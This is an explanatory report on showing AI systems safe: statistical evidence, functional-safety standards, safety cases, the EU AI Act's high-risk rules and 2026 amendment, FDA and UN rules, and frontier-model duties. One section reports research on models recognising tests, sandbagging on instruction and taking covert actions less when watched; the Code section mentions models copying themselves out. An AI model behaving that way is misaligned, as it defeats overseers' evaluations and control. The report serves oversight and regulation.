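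Finally, the developer can monitor the system in use and expand slowly. If 100 robots each meet 200 people a day, they reach 30 million encounters in about four years. Even after a test of 30,000 encounters without a collision, about three collisions could still occur in the next 30,000, so a cautious developer would start with a few slow robots and add more as collision-free encounters accumulate. Monitoring also catches changes in the surroundings, such as new electric scooters on the pavement. It can't prevent the first accident, so it is a poor substitute for other evidence where one failure could kill many people.

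### What functional-safety standards say about learned components

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. The main general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

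Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often hardware wears out. Software doesn't wear out. A software fault causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise, until someone changes the design. The standard therefore relies mainly on methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, with stricter methods at higher levels. These methods don't suit a learned model, which has no written specification.

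TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. A neural network can span more than one class because engineers can review its program code in the ordinary way but not what it has learned.

The report also grades how much safety depends on the AI. At usage level A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside the safety system, as the robot's camera model does if nothing else can trigger the brakes. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly. The camera model would be at this level if it only slowed the robot early, so that the laser had to stop the robot less often. At level D, the AI can't affect the safety function. A developer who can't show that a model is reliable enough for A1 can therefore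 redesign the system so that safety depends less on the model.

For Class II components, the Bureau of Indian Standards text has the developer check that the test data include every dangerous situation identified in the hazard analysis, cover its reasonable variations, and are large and diverse enough. The results should also stay stable when an input changes in ways that wouldn't matter to a person. For the robot, one dangerous situation might be a child crouching on the kerb. The test images would have to show children of different sizes, in different clothes and weather, and the model should still detect a child when a cloud passes. These checks can find gaps in the data for known hazards, but they don't address hazards that nobody identified.

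A new edition of the main standard will refer to these classes. BSI, the UK's standards body, published a draft for comment that applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft gives no route for Class III software. The vote on the first part of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on November 13, 2026. *Standards Development*, a web page from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

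TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. Its first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, Germany's standards body. The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 is published first, it will refer developers of Class II components to an unfinished document.

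Carmakers have more specific guidance. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, from an incomplete specification or a component that doesn't perform well enough. Under ISO 21448, carmakers look for dangerous scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of, and reduce the risk from each until it is no longer unreasonable. A new edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

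ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It also applies to uses outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as AI that tunes an engine. It doesn't set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because applications vary too much and the technology is changing too fast. Each project has to build its own argument that its AI is safe, and re-evaluate that argument periodically while the vehicles are in use. This leaves carmakers free to use new methods, but two carmakers could follow it and produce arguments of very different quality.

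### The safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in the setting where people will use it. Regulators in industries such as energy and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said that detailed design rules didn't make companies examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Typically the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a regulator or board decides whether to go ahead. They treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

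For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it hits fewer than 1 in 10 million of the people it meets while delivering groceries in one town, in daylight and at walking pace. The argument is that a collision requires both the camera and the laser to fail, and that the robot operates only under those conditions. The developer gives evidence for each part of the argument, then looks for reasons to doubt it.

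| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 clean encounters on the town's pavements | The robot met very few wheelchair users | 3,000 clean trials with wheelchair users, which support only 1 in 1,000 for them |
| The laser fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cases the camera misses | 3,000 clean staged trials with the camera switched off | One splash of mud could cover both sensors | The sensors sit on different sides of the robot, and it stops if either is dirty |
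| The robot drives only in daylight | The light sensor stopped it in all 500 trials | Shop staff might override the sensor before Christmas | Only the developer can change the setting |

Some doubts will remain. Nobody has tested the robot in snow, so the developer adds "no snow" to the main claim. The answer about wheelchair users is only partly satisfactory, and a reviewer might demand more trials before accepting that the claim holds for them. The developer should also state in the case what would invalidate it, such as a software update or a camera miss found while monitoring the robot in use.

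A safety case needs both test results and an explanation of why they are enough. Waymo distinguishes its safety case, which it uses to argue that a release is safe enough before it goes on the road, from its crash statistics, which it uses afterwards to check its methods.

### General-purpose models

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model that anyone with a free account can use. The case is meant to show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and testers check that the model lacks them. The developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and has to write a new case once improvements exceed it. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as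 an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sufficient.

The number in the objective plays a different role from the robot's 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, supporting the objective's number by observation would take 30 million years without a catastrophe. The case depends instead on the experts being right that a model without the listed capabilities can't cause a catastrophe.

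Counting failures in tests works badly even for smaller harms, because nobody has a list of the model's uses to sample from. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 30,000 test questions, the developer can claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 for questions like those. If users asked a billion such questions a day, that rate would still allow up to 100,000 dangerous answers. Real users will also ask things that the testers didn't anticipate. Attackers search for questions that produce dangerous answers and share them, so their attempts are neither independent nor typical.

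Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. One working cyberattack proves that the model can carry out an attack, but a failed attempt might only mean that the tester used a poor prompt or gave the model too few tools. If a model fails at a task in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, according to the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. More attempts lower this bound, but they don't rule out success with a better method that the testers haven't found.

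A model may also behave differently when people test it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its engine software did this, recognising emissions tests and reducing pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

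Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. Teun van der Weij and colleagues found in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that models could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on ordinary ones. This doesn't show that models would do so unprompted. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research came closer to testing unprompted behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was in a test, and it took fewer covert actions when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

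This breaks the assumption that trials resemble use, and more tests of the same kind won't fix that. Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use, and they can monitor models after release. They can also test whether the safeguards around a model would hold if it were trying to get past them. The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to do harm. For more capable models, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue that the safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities, but they say nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such models. Companies already base release decisions on model evaluations, so a false sense of security could have large consequences.

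### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the related criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review.

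The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after air-to-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A competent safety case would probably have exposed the danger, so the example counts against treating safety cases as a formality at least as much as against the method.

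Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to remind people to look for risks. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby go further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask developers to search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each. The last two columns of the robot's table follow this approach, which makes Leveson's search for danger part of the safety case. However, an author who wants to finish the project can still choose doubts that are easy to answer.

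Independent review protects better against that, especially if the reviewers earn credit for finding faults. The reviewers must understand the system and be able to test it themselves. Buhl and colleagues say that developers and regulators still have to build up the capacity to review safety cases for frontier models effectively.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but many of them write safety cases for a living and may be biased. A company that fills in a checklist, or decides informally that its model seems fine, can ignore awkward evidence as easily as one that writes a safety case, and it gives outsiders less of an argument to challenge.

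## When must an AI product be shown safe before it is sold or used?

Developers usually don't have to show anyone evidence that an AI system is safe before selling it, because governments require this only for some products and uses. The broadest demand for such evidence is in the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, before those requirements had taken effect. It postponed them, reworded the definition that determines which parts of a product they cover, and moved machines to separate rules.

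### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how people use it. Under Article 6(1), which covers the product route, the AI must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the product safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. These include laws on lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), most AI in smart thermostats, washing machines and televisions will fall outside the class because a failure is more likely to cause discomfort than injury.

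An AI system can also be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act because of how it is used. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Many of these uses, such as filtering CVs, threaten people's rights more than their physical safety, but the list also includes triaging emergency patients.

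A provider can leave a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act with the changes merged in, gives the conditions. One is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, as software that converts CVs to a common format might. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, but it must register the system and write down its reasons, which authorities can ask to see.

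### From risk analysis to CE marking

A company that wants to sell hospitals a triage tool must first set up a risk management process that continues for as long as the tool is in use. The company identifies foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse, such as nurses using the tool on children when it was designed for adults. It reduces these risks through the tool's design where it can, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must also test the tool against metrics and probability thresholds that it set in advance. If it set a limit of 10 wrongly discharged patients in 100,000, it can't raise the limit to 20 after a disappointing test.

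The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the setting where the system will operate, so records from a university hospital might not be enough for a tool used in a veterans' hospital. Article 60 allows providers to test a high-risk system in real conditions before they sell it, subject to safeguards.

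Before the sale, the company writes technical documentation that authorities can use to judge whether the tool complies, and keeps it for ten years afterwards. The tool has to log events automatically, which helps investigators reconstruct what it did. In the instructions, the company must tell the hospital how accurate the tool is, what could reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of patients.

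Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets nurses understand the tool's limits, overrule it and stop it, and that helps them remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such tools. These requirements apply to the design, so they can't ensure that a tired nurse will use the override.

Article 15 requires the tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The Act gives no figures, so the provider has to work out what is appropriate for the tool's purpose. The provider must also declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions. The tool must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the provider may use backups to achieve this. The tool must also resist attacks such as tampering with the training data.

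Article 15 also requires protection against feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. If the triage tool wrongly sends a patient home and nobody examines the patient again, the hospital's records may list that patient as healthy. Training on those records could then reinforce the tool's mistake.

The company also needs a quality management system, which sets out who does what and how the company controls changes. After the conformity assessment, it signs a declaration that the tool meets the requirements and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and chargers. The marking is the company's own statement, not proof that a public authority has tested the product. The tool needs a new assessment if the company later makes a change that it didn't plan for in the original one and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. All these duties also apply to an organisation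 that builds a high-risk system for its own use.

### Who performs the assessment?

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. Among these uses, outside assessors have a role only in biometrics. For products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are mostly private organisations that a member state approves and the manufacturer pays.

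| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| CV filter | The provider |
| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| Insulin pump with AI dosing | A notified body, under medical device law |
| Triage tool that is also a medical device | Whoever has to assess it under medical device law |
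| Toy with an AI safety component | A notified body, or the manufacturer if it has applied harmonised standards for all the toy and AI requirements |

The AI in the toy is high-risk even though the manufacturer can do without an outside assessment. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's law requires such an assessment, but the European Commission explains that a product counts as needing extra scrutiny even when its law allows self-assessment, provided that the law allows this only to manufacturers who follow harmonised standards. The risk class then doesn't depend on which procedure the manufacturer chooses. The amended Article 43 confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

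### The definition of a safety component

Under the 2024 wording of Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The first test depends on what the provider intends the component to do, as shown in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. The second depends on what happens when the component goes wrong, which is assessed from the system's design and an analysis of how it could fail.

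The 2024 Act didn't explain what a safety function was. The 2026 definition keeps both tests and adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by saying that the old definition was unclear and risked putting more systems in the high-risk class than their dangers warranted. They also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

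- Under paragraph 1a, AI is not a safety component if its only use is in non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, user assistance, quality control, service efficiency or performance.
- Under paragraph 1b, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever paragraph 1a says.
- Under paragraph 1c, a product doesn't meet the second condition of the product route if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

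### A brake, a battery and a camera

An AI emergency brake on a forklift is a safety component under both the old and the new wording, because its purpose is to stop the forklift before it hits someone. The Commission's draft gives a similar example of a camera that detects people near an industrial robot and stops the robot.

Whether an AI battery optimiser is a safety component depends on what could happen if it fails. Suppose it sets the charging speed to make the battery last longer, which is performance optimisation and not a safety function. Paragraph 1a excludes the optimiser if a separate circuit always cuts the current before the battery can overheat, because a bad decision would then only wear the battery out sooner. But if the AI alone controls the current, a bad decision could start a fire, so paragraph 1b includes it. Similarly, the Commission treats AI that makes combustion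 in gas appliances more efficient as a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire.

The same model can therefore be a safety component in one charger and not in another. This is consistent with the view that safety is a property of the system, and it gives manufacturers a good reason to install the circuit.

Even the dangerous optimiser isn't always high-risk, because the product also has to meet the second condition. The EU's law on radio equipment, which covers phones, lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves, and paragraph 1c disregards outside checks that concern only radio interference. An optimiser that could set a phone on fire would therefore probably not be high-risk. An optimiser in a portable ventilator would be, because a battery that ran out without warning could kill the patient and a notified body has to assess ventilators.

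Paragraph 1a excludes a quality-control camera that checks bottles for crooked labels. A camera that inspects brake discs for cracks is harder to classify. A missed crack could kill a driver, so a literal reading of the failure test would include the camera. But the camera is part of a factory inspection machine, not the car, and the test in the Commission's draft is whether there is danger "in the product context". The inspection machine may not need an outside assessment either. The camera is therefore probably not high-risk, which leaves the carmaker's general duty to sell safe brakes as the main protection. A camera that monitored a lift's cables for wear would have a safety function, because the Commission counts detecting wear in safety-related parts as one.

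### Convenience functions that can hurt people

There are good reasons for both the exclusion in paragraph 1a and the exception to it in paragraph 1b. Almost any part of a product could contribute to an injury. A car's music recommender, for example, might play something that startles the driver into swerving. If that possibility were enough to trigger the full requirements, companies would have to meet them for many products where doing so would prevent hardly any harm.

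But providers could easily avoid a rule based only on a system's intended purpose, because they state that purpose themselves. The Commission's example is a lane assistance system that the provider presents as a way to make driving more pleasant. If the system can steer the car into a collision, people need protection from it whatever its stated purpose.

Paragraph 1b prevails in any conflict, so the two rules are consistent, but the exclusion therefore saves providers less work than it seems to. A provider can't rely on the exclusion until someone has worked out what happens when the AI fails, which is a large part of the safety analysis the provider hoped to avoid. This might take minutes for a music recommender, but for the battery optimiser an engineer has to find out whether the cut-off circuit works in every situation, including when the AI's own fault has damaged it.

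The Act also doesn't specify how likely the danger must be. Under the Commission's draft, it must be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft gives no probability. If the circuit fails once in a million charges, competent engineers could disagree about whether the optimiser is a safety component.

The treatment of property damage is also unclear. The definition mentions property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. If a faulty optimiser could ruin an expensive battery without any risk of fire, the failure test in the definition seems to include the optimiser, paragraph 1a seems to exclude it, and paragraph 1b doesn't clearly reinstate it. The text is probably best read as excluding the optimiser, because the amendment was meant to narrow the class.

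The Commission has given only provisional guidance on these questions. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that its guidelines were due on 2 February 2026. The draft came out in May, before the amendment's wording was final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

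### New dates and missing standards

The requirements for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In December 2026 a provider can therefore still sell a CV filter in the EU without meeting these requirements. Existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices, still apply.

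Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Having one unit on the market by then exempts later units of the same model, so a company could sell one AI-controlled lift door in July 2028 and keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the requirements. This spares companies from reassessing old designs, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improvements that would make the full requirements apply. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

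The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. This made compliance more expensive than expected. Industry also pushed for a delay. According to IAPP, more than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, not how to show that a triage tool is accurate enough or that its data are representative.

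Companies can comply without harmonised standards, but they must then interpret words such as "appropriate" themselves, without a legal presumption that they comply. A toymaker also loses the option of assessing its own high-risk product. If the standards are late again, more manufacturers will need notified bodies at the same time.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment left most of the burden in place. The standards have to work across fields as different as healthcare, education and law enforcement, so a standard that suits one may mean little in another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. In her view, a provider that couldn't comply because a standard was missing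 may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives, and this uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers and money.

Raposo is right that a later deadline doesn't produce a standard. But the delay will still have been useful if the standards arrive in 2027, because providers won't have had to guess at them in 2026. The amendment also requires the Commission to ask for standards that cover AI and product requirements together. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit duplicate duties. Existing notified bodies whose competence has been checked can assess AI requirements under their current status, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. These measures address much of Raposo's complaint about duplication, but as she points out, they will work only if there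 are enough qualified assessors.

### Machines get their own rules

The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, the Act determines which AI is high-risk, but each product's own law has to impose the requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, such as forklifts, from Section A to Section B. An AI emergency brake, the clearest example of a safety component, is therefore outside the Act's direct requirements in both forklifts and cars.

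A new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It will do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, manufacturers should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. Parliament and the Council wanted to avoid overlapping rules and said that machinery needed its own approach, with protection consistent with the AI Act.

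Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the change in how machinery is regulated. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, and that the change has replaced clear duties with rules that nobody has written yet. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't require.

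The move itself won't delay protection for workers if the Commission meets its deadline, since lifts and medical devices don't have to meet the AI requirements before August 2028 either. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation already requires some machines with learning or autonomous control systems to record their safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. Investigators of the imagined near miss might be able to examine those records.

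The unions' argument about certainty is stronger. A lift manufacturer can already read its future AI requirements, but a forklift manufacturer can't. If the Commission is late again, as it was with the guidelines, lifts will have AI requirements before forklifts do.

The amendment requires the Commission's new rules to reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements on risk management, data, logs, oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. But the list omits the Act's duties for deployers, who in a warehouse are the employers. Workplace safety laws still bind employers, though these laws weren't written with AI in mind.

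### Medical devices in the United States

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices that carry significant risk may go on sale. It has authorised more than a thousand devices with AI, most of them through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

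Equivalence is a version of the "no worse than what it replaces" test, so it is only as demanding as the older device.

When developers keep updating a model, requiring a new clearance for every retrained version might lead a manufacturer to leave a known fault in place for months while it waited. Without any new clearances, though, the device could gradually become something the FDA had never reviewed. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, and the agency explained how in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024).

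A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes, which for a skin-cancer tool might include retraining the model on images from two new types of camera. The second is a protocol for making and checking the changes. It covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and how users will learn of the update. It might require the new version to find at least 95% of melanomas on light skin and at least 95% on dark skin, so that better results for one group can't hide worse results for the other. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

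Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release a version that meets it without seeking authorisation again. It can't use the plan to turn the tool into a breast cancer detector, because that would change the intended use.

The pass mark protects patients only if the company can't keep trying until it gets lucky. Suppose a version that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the company trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

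$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A plan can reduce this by limiting the number of attempts or by raising the pass mark after each failure.

Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and included it in the first assessment. The instructions must describe such changes. The FDA's guidance is much more specific about what the plan should contain. Neither approach helps much with a change the developer didn't foresee, such as an urgent repair after an accident reveals a new kind of error.

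### Automated driving under United Nations rules

Many countries approve cars under a UN agreement from 1958. A national authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval. The first regulation for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 157, dates from 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h.

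For some dangers, Regulation No. 157 compares the automated system with a model of a competent human driver. In the guidance attached to the regulation, when another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If this driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too. This makes "as good as a careful human" precise enough to test, but only in situations that somebody has modelled, and a city street has far too many kinds of situation to model them all.

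A UN working party has drafted general rules for automated driving systems. It approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case. Authorities would audit how the manufacturer manages safety, examine the safety case, and check its claims with tests on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer would have to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

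This combination suits the evidence better than a fixed driving test would, because a few weeks of road tests cover far less distance than Kalra and Paddock found necessary. But the authority must be able to find flaws in a long technical argument written by people who know the system much better than it does. A manufacturer might also seek approval in the country with the least demanding reviewers, since other countries would accept it.

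The US does not take part in the 1958 agreement. Carmakers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve driving software before it goes on the road. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

### What needs no prior approval

Most AI systems don't need approval from an outside body in any country. In the EU, these include ordinary chatbots, coding assistants and recommendation systems, as well as most high-risk systems, which their providers assess themselves. General product law still requires consumer products to be safe, but sellers don't have to prove this to anyone first. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and some systems are banned, including those that make intimate images of people without their consent.

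The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems that exist only for scientific research. A weapon's targeting software therefore needs no conformity assessment under the Act, although it is among the AI most likely to kill people. High-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements even if they are released as open source.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for its advice. The exclusion relies on doctors having time for that review, and a doctor with five minutes per patient may simply accept the recommendation.

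Medical device law in both Europe and the United States depends on a product's intended purpose, which creates another large gap. An app sold for calculating patients' painkiller doses is intended for medical use, so the law is likely to apply. A general chatbot may give the same advice to far more people, but it generally isn't a medical device if its developer doesn't offer or promote it for medical use. The developer can support that position by writing in the terms of use that the chatbot is not for medical advice, even if the developer knows that many people ask for such advice every day.

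## What must developers of the most capable models do before release?

As of December 2026, a company can release a frontier model in the EU or the United States without government permission, but it may have to meet some requirements first. Some rules require only disclosure, such as publishing test results or sending them to a regulator. Others prescribe a process, such as testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons and adding safeguards if it does. An outcome rule would forbid releasing a model that is too dangerous, however carefully the developer had tested it. A careless developer can comply with a disclosure rule by reporting weak tests honestly, and with some process rules by testing well and then recklessly releasing the model anyway.

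### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a web edition of the provision, sets out four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents, and it must protect the model and the computers that store it from intruders. The article doesn't define how much risk may remain, so it mainly regulates the provider's process.

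Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

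### The Code of Practice, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, the developer must first write a framework for assessing and controlling systemic risk, and approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market.

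The developer then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It also looks for others, such as threats to public health. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down a chain of hospitals.

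To analyse a risk, the developer gathers background information, such as records of past attacks, and tests the model. The tests must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed questions, and the testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

Next, the developer compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four listed risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability. For example, a model might reach one tier if it can break into a poorly defended company network in half of its attempts, and a higher tier if it can break into a well-defended network equally often. The developer must explain which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would then be acceptable.

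The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, models improve after testing and attackers get around safeguards. If the model broke into the poorly defended network in 40% of attempts, a cautious developer would treat it as having reached the first tier, since better tools could easily raise that rate to the 50% threshold. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

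If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could train the model to refuse requests for attacks, filter its answers or offer it only to vetted security firms. It must also protect the model from theft, at least by insiders and by a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. Under the Code, insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

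Finally, the developer sends a report justifying the release to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report resembles a safety case and must state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluators took part, the developer must explain why.

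The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the developer first sends a shorter version. People could therefore use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the full argument that it is safe.

The duty not to proceed with an unacceptable model is much weaker in practice than an outcome rule, because the developer chooses the tiers, the margin and the safeguards. However, the Code requires the developer to give reasons for those choices, so the AI Office has something specific to challenge.

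### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

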